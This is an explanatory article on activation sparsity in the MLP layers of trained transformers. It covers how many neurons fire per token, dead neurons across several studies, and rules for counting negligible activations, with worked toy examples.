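# Activation sparsity in the MLP layers of trained transformers

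## What does it mean for a neuron in a transformer to be inactive?

Activation sparsity means that most neurons in a layer of a neural network output zero, or nearly zero, on any one input. It occurs in transformers, the architecture behind almost all current language models, even though the usual training objective rewards only predicting text, not producing zeros. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2023) found that only about 3% of the neurons in a trained T5-Base, a Google language model, were active on an average token.

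A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token with a vector (a list of numbers). In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, then a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately and adds the result back to it. Activation sparsity concerns the MLPs, which many papers call feed-forward layers. They hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020).

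### The MLP as a sum over neurons

A neuron, in this setting, is one hidden unit of an MLP together with its input weights, its activation function and its output weights. T5-Base has 3,072 of them in each layer. Each neuron takes the dot product of the token's vector with its input weights (multiply entry by entry, add up the products) and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the pre-activation, and it is large when the token's vector points in roughly the same direction as the input weights. The activation function turns the pre-activation into the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds that multiple of its output weights to the block's result. As a formula:

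MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x + bᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the token's vector, f is the activation function, and neuron i has input weights kᵢ, bias bᵢ and output weights vᵢ. In the original transformer, f is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Geva and colleagues call the input weights "keys" and the output weights "values". They studied which texts activate individual neurons in a 16-layer language model. One neuron in the first layer responded most strongly to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the sixth to military text ending in "base" or "bases". Human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for each of 160 sampled neurons. The annotators saw only the 25 texts that activated each neuron most, so we can learn little about weaker activations from their findings.

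Take a toy MLP with four ReLU neurons and no biases, and a token whose vector is (2, −1):

| Neuron | Input weights | Pre-activation | After ReLU | Output weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −3 | 0 | (1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | 3 | 3 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| 4 | (0, 2) | −2 | 0 | (−1, 2) | (0, 0) |

Neurons 2 and 4 have negative pre-activations, so their activations are zero and they add nothing to the sum. The block's output is (2, 0) + (0, 3) = (2, 3), which the transformer adds to the token's vector to get (4, 2). A ReLU neuron is inactive on a token when its activation is zero, so its output weights have no effect on the result for that token.

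A different set of neurons may be inactive for the next token. If its vector is (−1, 2), the pre-activations are 1, 3, −3 and 4, and only neuron 3 is inactive. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) includes this dependence on the input in its definition of activation sparsity. Activation sparsity is different from pruning, which permanently removes weights from a model.

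Once the input determines which neurons are active, the rest of the MLP's computation is linear, as Glorot, Bordes and Bengio pointed out in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011). For example, the toy MLP maps every vector (a, b) that activates only neurons 1 and 3 to (2a + 2b, a − b). ReLU is also flat below zero, so a small change to an inactive neuron's weights doesn't change the output, and the gradient for those weights from that token is zero. Glorot and colleagues considered whether this would make networks harder to train, and compared ReLU with softplus, a smooth version with no exact zeros, on four image datasets. Without a separate pre-training stage, ReLU had the lower error on all four (for instance, 1.43% against 1.77% on handwritten digits).

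### Half the neurons are active before training starts

The active fraction of a layer is the share of its neurons that are active on a token, averaged over tokens. In a ReLU layer with random weights, it is about 50%. Developers usually draw the initial weights from a distribution symmetric around zero and set the biases to zero. A neuron is then exactly as likely to have input weights −k as k, and negating the weights flips the sign of the pre-activation. Each pre-activation is therefore equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the token's vector. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He et al., 2015) used this symmetry to work out how large a network's initial weights should be.

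In a layer as wide as T5-Base's, this predicts that 1,536 of the 3,072 neurons will be active. If the draws are independent, the count for a given token will be within about 55 of that number 95% of the time, so the active fraction will stay between roughly 48% and 52%. Measurements agree with this prediction. Glorot and colleagues reported about 50% zeros after initialisation in 2011, and Li and colleagues saw the same at the start of T5's training. *BitSparse* (2026) found it again in a 162-million-parameter transformer with a squared ReLU, which is zero for the same inputs as ReLU.

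A layer with half its neurons inactive has therefore not become sparse through training. The effect of training has to be measured from a baseline of 50% active neurons, not 100%. Papers also differ in which fraction they report. Li and colleagues give the percentage of nonzero activations, while *BitSparse* gives the share of zeros, so its figure of 0.82 late in training means that 18% are active.

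### Activation functions without exact zeros

Many later transformers replaced ReLU with smoother functions. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed GELU(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU, also called Swish, multiplies z by the sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Both come close to ReLU for large positive and large negative inputs, but neither gives exactly zero for an ordinary negative input. Neurons 2 and 4 of the toy MLP would have activations of about −0.004 and −0.05 with GELU, and about −0.14 and −0.24 with SiLU. Counting nonzero entries would then class all four neurons as active, so the count would not be a useful measure of sparsity.

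Li and colleagues avoided this problem in their vision model by replacing GELU with ReLU before training, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Researchers studying a model that is already trained need another rule for which activations count as negligible.

Most current language models complicate the matter further with a gated MLP. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several versions, in which each neuron has a second set of input weights uᵢ and contributes

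f(kᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x) vᵢ

The version with SiLU as f is called SwiGLU, and the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families all use it, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). A gated MLP has three weight matrices instead of the older design's two, so Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to keep the comparison fair. SwiGLU still predicted held-out text better than ReLU (a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677, where lower is better), though Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

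A gated neuron's contribution can be small because either the gate or the second projection is small. It can also be large when the gate value is near zero. For example, a SiLU output of −0.24 multiplied by a second projection of 50 gives −12, so looking at the gate alone can mislead. Shazeer's ReGLU uses ReLU as the gate, which brings back exact zeros.

### Two averages that are easy to confuse

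Picture a grid with a row for every neuron and a column for every token, and a mark wherever the neuron is active on the token. The share of marks in one column is the share of neurons active on that token. The share of marks in one row is the share of tokens on which that neuron is active. Averaged over the whole grid, the columns and the rows must give the same number, since both count the same marks. An active fraction of 25% therefore leaves open how the activity is spread, as two made-up layers of four neurons on four tokens show:

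| | Layer A: active on tokens | Layer A: share of tokens | Layer B: active on tokens | Layer B: share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 1 | 25% |
| Neuron 2 | none | 0% | 2 | 25% |
| Neuron 3 | none | 0% | 3 | 25% |
| Neuron 4 | none | 0% | 4 | 25% |
| Share of neurons active on each token | 25% | | 25% | |

Three of the four neurons in layer A are dead, meaning they are never active on any token in a large sample. Deleting them would lose nothing, so layer A is effectively a one-neuron layer. In layer B, each neuron is active on a different token. Only layer B's sparsity might help us understand how a model sorts its inputs.

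By symmetry, a neuron in an untrained layer has a 50% chance, over random draws of its weights, of being active on a given token. But once the weights are drawn, the neuron won't necessarily be active on half of all tokens. If the token vectors tend to share a direction, a neuron whose initial weights point the same way will be active on nearly all of them, and one whose weights point the opposite way will be active on almost none.

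Neuroscientists have separate names for these quantities: population sparseness for many neurons on one stimulus, lifetime sparseness for one neuron over many stimuli. A common measure for both, which *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* takes from Vinje and Gallant, does not need exact zeros:

S = [1 − (Σ rᵢ/n)² / (Σ rᵢ²/n)] / (1 − 1/n)

The rᵢ are the responses of n neurons to one stimulus for population sparseness, or of one neuron to n stimuli for lifetime sparseness. S is 0 when all responses are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. If every active neuron in the table has an activation of 1, population sparseness is 1 on every token in both layers, while lifetime sparseness is 1 for every neuron in layer B but 0 for neuron 1 in layer A.

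*Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* describes recordings from rats in which only a small fraction of neurons responded vigorously to any given tone. The neurons were broadly tuned to frequency, so narrow tuning does not explain the sparseness. It arose because half of the cells did not respond to any of the sounds and the responses of the others were brief and weak. A low active fraction in a transformer could also have more than one cause, so it needs the same neuron-by-neuron check before anyone interprets it.

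### Why inactive neurons draw attention

Skipping inactive neurons could reduce computation. By the formula that Li and colleagues give, adding up the output weights in a T5-Base layer takes about 4.7 million arithmetic operations per token if every neuron is active, and about 0.13 million if 2.7% are. The input weights are harder to skip because they are needed to compute the pre-activation, whose sign determines whether a neuron is active. Li and colleagues suggest using approximate search to find the neurons likely to be active, but they don't test whether this would make the model perform worse. Current chips are also built for dense arithmetic. When Li and colleagues kept only the 128 largest activations per layer in an 11-billion-parameter T5, the time to generate a token fell by around 10%, far less than the operation count would suggest. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language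 Models* (2026) reports speedups in models trained with a penalty that reduces the average number of nonzero activations to below 30 per layer.

The other reason is that inactive neurons may be a clue to how a model represents information. Glorot and colleagues argued in 2011 that almost any change to the input alters most entries of a dense representation, whereas a small change could leave roughly the same units active in a sparse one. They also cited an estimate that 1 to 4% of the brain's neurons are active at one time. Neither point establishes what the active neurons in a language model represent.

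Interpretability researchers mostly describe models in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a direction in the space of activations. This direction often does not line up with a single neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to several unrelated properties, in this case academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others, and the interference stays low only if few features are active at once. Superposition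 remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Dictionary learning starts from this hypothesis and searches for a large set of directions such that each activation vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. Bricken and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild the activations from a few active units, and split a 512-neuron layer into 4,096 features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) summarizes the hypothesis as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. This summary does not include the number of active neurons, so when only 3% of a layer's neurons are active on a token, that may be because the token has few features, or the two counts may have little relation to each other.

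## How many neurons fire on a token, and are they always the same ones?

On an average token, trained ReLU transformers activate only a few percent of their MLP neurons. In an early report of this, *MoEfication* (2021), Zhang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of T5 on specific language tasks and counted the active neurons. In the 700-million-parameter T5-Large, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. Geva and colleagues had earlier found 10% to 50% of neurons active in models trained on less data. In an untrained layer, about 50% are active, so Zhang and colleagues guessed that those earlier models did not make full use of their parameters.

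Li and colleagues trained T5-Base from scratch to fill in missing stretches of words in web text. At the end of training, an average of 2.7% of activations were nonzero across the model's 24 MLP layers (the paper's abstract gives 3.0%). The share ranged from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. Each layer has 3,072 neurons, so on average about 83 were active per token, with 34 in the sparsest layer and 369 in the densest. In ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images, 6.3% of activations were nonzero at the end of training.

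Measurements on other models mostly give figures of the same order:

| Model | Activation function | Neurons active on an average token | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | ReLU | 2.7% | Li and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | ReLU | 6.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Nemotron-H-8B | Squared ReLU | 7.3% | *BitSparse* |
| Modded-NanoGPT, 162 million parameters | Squared ReLU | 18% | *BitSparse* |

Nemotron-H-8B is an NVIDIA language model in which Mamba layers, an alternative to attention, move most of the information between tokens. It has 24 MLP layers of 21,504 neurons each, so an average of 7.3% active is about 1,560 neurons per layer. The measurement covers 1,048,576 tokens of web text. The average varied little between batches of text, and the densest of the 256 batches had 8.2% active. Layers differed more, with 2.8% active in one of the first and 13.5% in one near the middle. *BitSparse* counts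 exact zeros after squaring, which can turn a tiny positive number into zero. In the number format used, this only happens to values below about 10⁻¹⁹, so it can't account for much of the measured sparsity.

OPT, a family of ReLU language models from Meta, is sparser. *ReLU Strikes Back* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2023) found 4% of neurons active in the versions with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and 3% in the one with 6.7 billion. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* reports a higher share, 911 of 5,632 neurons (16%), in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without any sparsity penalty. All of these figures are far below 50%, but they vary several-fold, so the share of active neurons is not about 3% in every transformer.

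### Where the low counts hold

Li and colleagues also found low counts in models other than T5 and on different data. T5's layer-by-layer percentages were almost the same on held-out text as on the training text, so the sparsity is not a by-product of memorised examples. Vision transformers trained on 1.3 million and on 14 million images had similar active fractions. Every layer was sparse in every configuration, although the first few and last few layers were usually denser than those in between. BERT, an older language model that they retrained with ReLU, had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. T5 also stayed sparse when they trained it further to answer questions.

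Zhang and colleagues replaced the activation function in a trained BERT-Large with ReLU and continued training for 400 steps, compared with roughly 10,000 steps in the original training. More than 80% of inputs then activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

Results vary more outside transformers. MLP-Mixer is an image model built from MLPs, without attention. Half of its MLPs process each image patch separately, as a transformer's do, and in the first four layers the fraction of their neurons that were active almost exactly matched the vision transformer's. The other half mix information between patches, and more than 50% of their neurons were active. Li and colleagues suspect that these layers, with 384 neurons, are too narrow to become sparse. In ResNets, which are convolutional image networks, more than 10% of activations were nonzero in every layer. Batch normalisation, which rescales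 pre-activations in ResNets but not in transformers, doesn't seem to explain the difference, because removing it changed little in most layers.

The effect of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, is harder to test. Developers train transformers with Adam or one of its relatives, and Li and colleagues could not get plain stochastic gradient descent to train T5 or ViT well, so they compared it with Adam on ResNets instead. Adam gave fewer active neurons in some layers and about the same number in others. Sparsity therefore doesn't require Adam in a ResNet, but the question remains open for transformers.

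### Different tokens activate different neurons

T5 is much closer to layer B of the made-up example above, where the activity is spread over all the neurons, than to layer A, where the same 3% are active on every token and the rest are dead. Li and colleagues checked this by running a pretrained T5-Base on 409,600 tokens and recording how often each neuron in the first encoder layer was active. A few were active on around half of the tokens. About 93.5% were active on fewer than 10% of tokens, and 99% were active on more than 1%. The least active neuron fired on about 0.001% of tokens, or roughly four, so no neuron was dead. The other layers looked similar.

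Some neurons tend to fire together, however. Zhang and colleagues sorted the neurons of each layer into groups of 32 that were often active together, then trained a small network to predict which groups an input would need. (Models built from such groups from the start are called mixtures of experts, hence the paper's title.) With only 20% of the neurons in use, T5-Large scored 79.0% on a reading comprehension test, against 81.3% for the full model. With randomly formed groups, it scored 75.0%. A few groups can cover most of an input's active neurons only because neurons in the same group tend to fire together.

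The groups were also used unequally. In T5-Small, a fifth of the groups were selected for each input, so with even use each group would have been selected for 20% of inputs. Some were selected for more than 80% and others for less than 10%. The inputs for a rarely selected group resembled each other more than they resembled the inputs for other groups, while the most often selected groups were used for inputs of all kinds. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the layers contain both general-purpose and specialised groups.

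Mirzadeh and colleagues found that about half of a layer's neurons in OPT-6.7B were still unused after 150 tokens. If each token activated a new random 3% of the neurons, the share still unused would be 0.97¹⁵⁰, or about 1%. Successive tokens therefore reuse many of the same neurons. This has at least two possible explanations. Neighbouring tokens may share a topic and so activate the same neurons, or some neurons may be active often and others hardly ever, whatever the text. The count of unused neurons alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

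### A first layer that uses an eighth of its neurons

The most detailed measurements of reuse come from Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*. They trained a model with six layers to predict the next token of web text. The model is small but its MLPs are very wide, with 32,768 neurons in each layer. For every layer they counted the neurons active on a single token, those active at least once in a sequence of 512 tokens, and those active at least once in a batch of 16 sequences, or 8,192 tokens:

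| Layer | Active on a token | Active somewhere in a sequence | Active somewhere in a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| Second | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| Third | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| Fourth | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% |
| Fifth | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| Last | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

The first and last layers activate similar shares of their neurons on an average token, 4.1% and 3.0%, but they draw them from pools of very different sizes. The first layer's pool is 13.3% of its neurons, so nearly a third of the pool is active on an average token. The last layer's pool is 95.6% of its neurons, and only about 3% of that pool is active at a time. A single sequence activates 92% of the first layer's pool, but only 61% of the last layer's.

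Individual neurons show the same contrast. Among neurons that activate at least once in a sequence, the median neuron in the first layer is active on 13.5% of the tokens, and the most active tenth are active on nearly 95% or more. In the fifth layer, the median is 0.5%, and 90% of these neurons are active on fewer than 4% of the tokens, or at most 20 out of 512.

Wild and Anderson relate this to two extreme ways of encoding information. In one, every neuron is active on every token, and the information is in how strongly each is active. In the other, each neuron is either on or off, and the information is in which ones are on. They think the first layer is closer to encoding by strength and the last layers are closer to on-off encoding. This is an interpretation of activity counts, since they did not examine what any neuron responds to.

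The layers also became sparse at different times. The share of neurons active per token fell first in the last layer, then in each earlier layer in turn, with few exceptions. The first layer's pool of active neurons shrank later, in a separate process. Nearly all of its neurons (97.0%) were active somewhere in the first training batch, and few dropped out in the first 8,000 steps. The pool then shrank sharply, and by the end of training 83.8% of the layer's neurons had switched off. As it shrank, the remaining neurons became active on more tokens, while neurons in other layers became active on fewer.

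In the last layer, 87.5% of the neurons were active in the first batch. Training switched off 3.8% of the layer's neurons and switched on 12.2%, so the number of active neurons rose. The layer started with more silent neurons than the first layer, even though both had the same kind of random weights. The likely reason is that an untrained network already shifts the vectors passing through it in a common direction, which leaves some neurons in the later layers with a negative input for every token.

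### Does the model need its unused neurons?

A neuron that doesn't fire on any of 8,192 tokens may be dead, or it may fire only on rare inputs. Wild and Anderson tested whether the difference matters for training. At step 50,000 of a million-step run, they recorded which neurons were active anywhere in the current batch and forced all the others to zero from then on. This removed about 30% of the model's neurons. They found no statistical difference in accuracy between runs with and without the mask. When they removed the same share of neurons at random, performance collapsed.

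The random comparison shows that removing an arbitrary 30% of neurons would have hurt the model's performance. The test does not show that the masked neurons were inactive on all text. A neuron that is active on one token in 100,000 has a 92% chance of being inactive throughout a batch of 8,192 tokens, and masking it might not measurably change average accuracy.

The obvious next thought is that the model was simply too wide and had neurons to spare. Wild and Anderson checked this by training a second model in which each layer had only as many neurons as the same layer had used in an earlier run. If the unused neurons were surplus, the second model should have used nearly all of its smaller supply. Instead, each layer used about the same fraction as before:

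| Layer | Neurons available in first run | Used | Neurons available in second run | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 32,768 | 7,455 (22.7%) | 7,455 | 1,364 (18.2%) |
| Third | 32,768 | 22,743 (69.4%) | 22,743 | 16,079 (70.6%) |
| Last | 32,768 | 32,200 (98.2%) | 32,200 | 31,730 (98.5%) |

The second model, which started without the unused neurons, also performed substantially worse, even though removing them at step 50,000 had not hurt performance. Wild and Anderson suggest that only a certain fraction of randomly initialised neurons can become useful in a given layer, so a wider layer starts with more good candidates. They did not test this further, but it would explain both results, because the unused neurons would have mattered only as candidates early in training.

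### Accident or part of learning?

Wild and Anderson doubt that the usual account of how ReLU neurons die explains what they saw. In that account, an unusual batch produces a large gradient step that pushes a neuron's pre-activation below zero for every input. The gradient through the neuron is then zero too, so it never recovers. But silent neurons did recover, because the embeddings and attention layers beneath an MLP keep changing and can shift its inputs enough for a neuron to fire again. Such accidents should also be most common when the learning rate is highest, which was in the first several thousand steps, but very few neurons switched off then. And random accidents wouldn't explain why one layer lost most of its neurons while another gained some.

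This is good evidence of a systematic cause, but the learning-rate experiments in the same paper complicate that conclusion. Lowering the peak learning rate from the standard 0.003 to 0.001 raised the share of neurons used in a batch from 13.3% to 37.4% in the first layer, and from 69.7% to 77.2% in the whole model. The accident account predicts fewer losses at a lower learning rate, as happened here, but raising the peak to 0.005 did not increase the losses (19.9% of neurons were used in the first layer and 69.9% overall). These comparisons are also noisy. The first run of the retraining experiment used the standard settings and ended with 22.7% of the first layer in use instead of 13.3%, so differences of ten points between single runs are weak evidence about the effect of the learning rate.

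*Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) describes another way neurons can die, caused by the optimizer. Muon is a recent optimizer that several developers use for large language models. It takes the matrix of recent average gradients for a layer's input weights, with one row per neuron, and rescales it to change the weights equally strongly in every direction of the input space. The size of the update can still differ between neurons. If a neuron's row has length at most ε, and σ is the matrix's smallest singular value (its strength in its weakest direction), the neuron's row in the update has length at most ε/σ. A neuron with a very small gradient therefore gets a very small update. It contributes little, so its next gradient is small too, and it falls further behind the other neurons.

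Dewulf and colleagues saw this in models with gated MLPs and in one with squared ReLU, where the neurons with the smallest updates stopped contributing early and never recovered. Making the updates equally large for all neurons eliminated dead neurons and, in a 340-million-parameter model, lowered the validation loss from 2.591 to 2.561. This is compatible with Wild and Anderson's masking test, where removing silent neurons did no harm, because a neuron that contributes nothing once dead may still become useful if training keeps it active.

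### Dead neurons in larger language models

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for dead neurons in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They used more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, code, legal text, medical abstracts and forum posts. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead, meaning they were never active on any of this text. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network.

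Their explanation is that early layers mostly deal with shallow patterns, such as individual words. The number of these patterns is limited, so a wide layer can give some of them their own neurons. Later layers handle finer distinctions of meaning, which are too numerous for this.

Voita and colleagues support this with what they call token detectors, neurons that respond to between one and five tokens. A detector is active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appears, and almost never otherwise. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 of them. One in an early layer is active on "weather", with or without a capital letter or a preceding space. Detectors in different layers mostly cover different tokens. No single layer covers more than about 1,500, but the whole model covers over 10,000. For most detectors, the output weights also make the model less likely to predict the token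 that activated them.

Some other neurons respond to a token's position, regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons are each active only in certain ranges of positions, and together these ranges cover the document. Which neurons are active on a token can therefore depend on the word, its neighbours or its position in the document.

Token detectors support the idea of dedicated neurons, but they don't explain why other neurons are dead. If dead neurons are those left over once a layer has covered its shallow patterns, a narrower layer should have a smaller share of them. In Wild and Anderson's retraining experiment, however, a first layer cut to less than a quarter of its width still left 82% of its neurons unused. The two studies also differ on how often the remaining neurons are active. In OPT, the layers with the most dead neurons are those whose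 other neurons are active most rarely. In the six-layer model, the remaining neurons in the first layer are active more often than neurons in any other layer. Both studies find dead neurons concentrated in the early layers, but those layers seem to be doing different things in the two models.

Dewulf and colleagues found dead neurons in two recent open models trained with Muon. The gated MLPs in these models don't produce exact zeros, so the researchers counted a neuron as dead if its output was below 5% of the typical size for its layer and its input weights would receive less than 1% of the average update, measured by squared length. Rnj-1, with 8.3 billion parameters, has about 5,630 dead neurons out of 524,288, mostly in the early layers. In Laguna-XS.2 they looked at the first layer, the only one with an ordinary MLP, and found that about 28% of its 8,192 neurons were dead. Nearly all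 of the neurons that were dead on web text were also dead on code and mathematics, so they probably don't specialise in some kind of text missing from the sample.

### Why do the studies disagree?

The counts range from no dead neurons at all to most of a layer:

| Study | Model | Tokens checked | Silent or dead neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | T5-Base | 409,600 | None in the first encoder layer |
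| Wild and Anderson | Six layers, 32,768 neurons each | 8,192 | 87% in the first layer, 4% in the last |
| Voita and colleagues | OPT, 66 billion parameters | Over 20 million | Over 70% in some early layers, none in the second half |
| *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* | Trained with the recommended sparsity penalty | About 1 million | Over 30% |

The penalty in the last row pushes activations towards zero, so those dead neurons are partly a product of the method. The other three models had no such penalty.

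Sample size affects how many neurons look dead, because a neuron may fire only on tokens outside the sample, but it explains less of the difference between studies than one might expect. In T5's first layer, 99% of the neurons were active on more than 1% of tokens. Each of these should be active about 80 times or more in a batch of 8,192 tokens, so even a sample as small as Wild and Anderson's would have shown almost the whole layer to be alive. Nor can sample size explain the difference between OPT and T5. A larger sample should find fewer dead neurons, but Voita and colleagues found far more in OPT than Li and colleagues found in T5, using about 50 times as many tokens. Voita and colleagues allow that some of their neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. Such a neuron would probably have to be active less than once in several million tokens, which is much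 rarer than anything in T5.

The choice of layer doesn't explain the disagreement either, because all three studies looked at the earliest layers. Two found heavy losses there, and the third found none.

Width may contribute to the difference, since T5-Base has less than a tenth as many neurons per layer as the six-layer model, and Wild and Anderson found that narrower models use a larger share of their neurons. But when they narrowed the first layer to 7,455 neurons, about 2.4 times the width of T5-Base's layers, most of its neurons still went unused. A lower learning rate raised the share of neurons used in the first layer only to 37.4%.

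Nobody has isolated the effects of the remaining differences. T5's encoder reads text in both directions and learns to fill gaps, while OPT and the six-layer model read from left to right and predict the next token. The models also differ in their optimizers and initial weights. Where a model normalises its vectors may also matter. The 350-million-parameter OPT model is the only one in its family that does so after each attention and MLP block instead of before, and it has no dead neurons. Voita and colleagues could not confirm that this is the cause, because there is only one such model. The most direct evidence is for the optimizer. Dewulf and colleagues eliminated dead neurons by changing the updates while keeping the architecture and data the same, but they showed this only for Muon, which came out after T5 and OPT.

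## Are models without ReLU sparse too?

Models without ReLU are not sparse if only exact zeros count. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the sparse OPT models with two that don't use ReLU. They found that 1% of MLP activations were zero in Falcon 7B, which uses GELU, and 0% in Llama 7B, which has a gated MLP with SiLU. Most current models don't use ReLU either, so researchers have to count activations that are small enough to ignore, and the result depends heavily on how they define "small enough".

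### Similar accuracy with and without zeros

Mirzadeh and colleagues also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model from scratch several times, on 100 billion tokens, changing only the activation function. All the functions had the form

f(z) = z · σ(βz)

where σ is the sigmoid. Setting β to 1 gives SiLU, 1.7 gives a close approximation of GELU, and very large values approach ReLU. They also tried β = 8. The models reached similar accuracy, but the larger β was, the more activations were zero or close to it. A model can therefore learn the same task about equally well with very different levels of sparsity.

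*ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports a worse result for plain ReLU. In its 1.3-billion-parameter models, also trained on 100 billion tokens, ReLU lagged behind SwiGLU throughout training, while ReGLU and squared ReLU matched SwiGLU by the end. This is compatible with the earlier result, because Mirzadeh and colleagues kept OPT's ungated MLP, while Zhang and colleagues compared plain ReLU with gated designs. In both studies, at least one function with exact zeros did as well as the smooth ones.

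Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced GELU in a trained Falcon model and SiLU in a trained Llama model with ReLU, then continued training for 30 billion tokens. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 66.8% to 65.2% in Falcon and from 68.4% to 67.1% in Llama. Afterwards, 94% of Falcon's activations were zero, compared with 62% of Llama's, which is not far above the 50% expected in an untrained layer. The distribution of pre-activations hardly changed during the extra training, so most of Falcon's pre-activations must already have been negative when the model used GELU. By this test, the original Falcon was sparse and the original Llama was only mildly sparse, although almost none of their activations were exactly zero.

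### Which activations are negligible?

The simplest rule counts a neuron as inactive if the absolute value of its activation is below a fixed threshold ε. The absolute value matters because SiLU outputs can be as low as −0.28, and a rule that discarded everything below 0.01 would discard these but keep an output of 0.02. A bigger problem is that layers work on different scales. Zhang and colleagues found that the average size of a neuron's output in LLaMA-2 7B grows with depth, so a threshold that suits an early layer is too low for a late one. In a gated MLP, a threshold on the gate also doesn't account for the second projection or the output weights.

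*ReLU² Wins* therefore proposed a measure based on each neuron's whole contribution to the layer's output, nᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x)vᵢ. It is called CETT, for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". For a given ε, let D be the set of neurons whose contributions have length below ε. Then

CETT(x) = ‖Σ_{i∈D} nᵢ‖ / ‖MLP(x)‖

CETT is the relative error in the layer's output when the neurons in D are left out. The researchers choose the largest ε that keeps the average CETT below a target, such as 0.2. They count the neurons in D as inactive, and the active fraction is the share of neurons not in D.

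In LLaMA-2 7B, leaving out 70% of the neurons gave a CETT of 0.2 and lowered benchmark performance by about 1%. Leaving out 95% lowered it by more than 5%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, performance started to drop faster at a CETT of about 0.2 whichever activation function they used, so the researchers recommend that target. CETT measures the length of the omitted neurons' summed contributions, so it can be low either because those neurons did little or because their contributions cancelled each other.

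In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-picked target with one based on the model's predictions. Their measure, CETT-PPL-1%, uses the CETT target at which perplexity on a validation text rises by 1%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so this is an increase in loss of about 0.01. They find the target by binary search between 0 and 1. At each step, they leave out the neurons that the current target allows and measure perplexity, then raise the target if perplexity has risen by less than 1% and lower it otherwise.

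This measure also changes the result for ReLU models. In one with 0.8 billion parameters, it gave an active fraction 61% lower than counting exact zeros did, so many of the nonzero activations barely mattered. The 1% tolerance lowered average benchmark scores by only 0.16 points in commonsense reasoning and 0.30 in reading comprehension, but a 5% tolerance lowered reading comprehension by 2.2 points. Luo and colleagues found that CETT gave lower perplexity at any given sparsity than using a fixed threshold or keeping the same number of neurons in every layer. They warn that the result depends on the validation text. By their measure, SiLU models with up to 1.2 billion parameters level off at around 38% to 41% active neurons, compared with 6% to 8% for ReLU models.

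The top-p rule needs less information. It sorts the entries of a vector by absolute value and keeps the largest ones until they hold a fraction p of the total. In symbols, it keeps the smallest set K for which

Σ_{i∈K} |aᵢ| ≥ p · Σᵢ |aᵢ|

Since it doesn't use the output weights, it works on any vector in the model, including vectors that don't consist of neuron activations.

### The same ten neurons under four rules

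Suppose a layer has ten neurons with these activations:

5, −2, 1, −0.5, 0.5, 0.4, −0.3, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1

For simplicity, assume the neurons' output weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The length of a sum of contributions is then the square root of the sum of the squared activations.

| Rule | Neurons dropped | Active fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact zeros | 0 | 100% |
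| Fixed threshold of 0.2 | 3 | 70% |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 5 | 50% |
| CETT with a target of 0.2 | 7 | 30% |

The absolute values add up to 10, so top-p has to keep entries that add up to at least 9. The five largest are enough, since 5 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 9. For CETT, the layer's output has length 5.55. The seven smallest contributions have a combined length of 0.88, so dropping them gives an error of 0.88 / 5.55 = 0.16. Also dropping the neuron with activation 1 would raise the error to 0.24, above the target.

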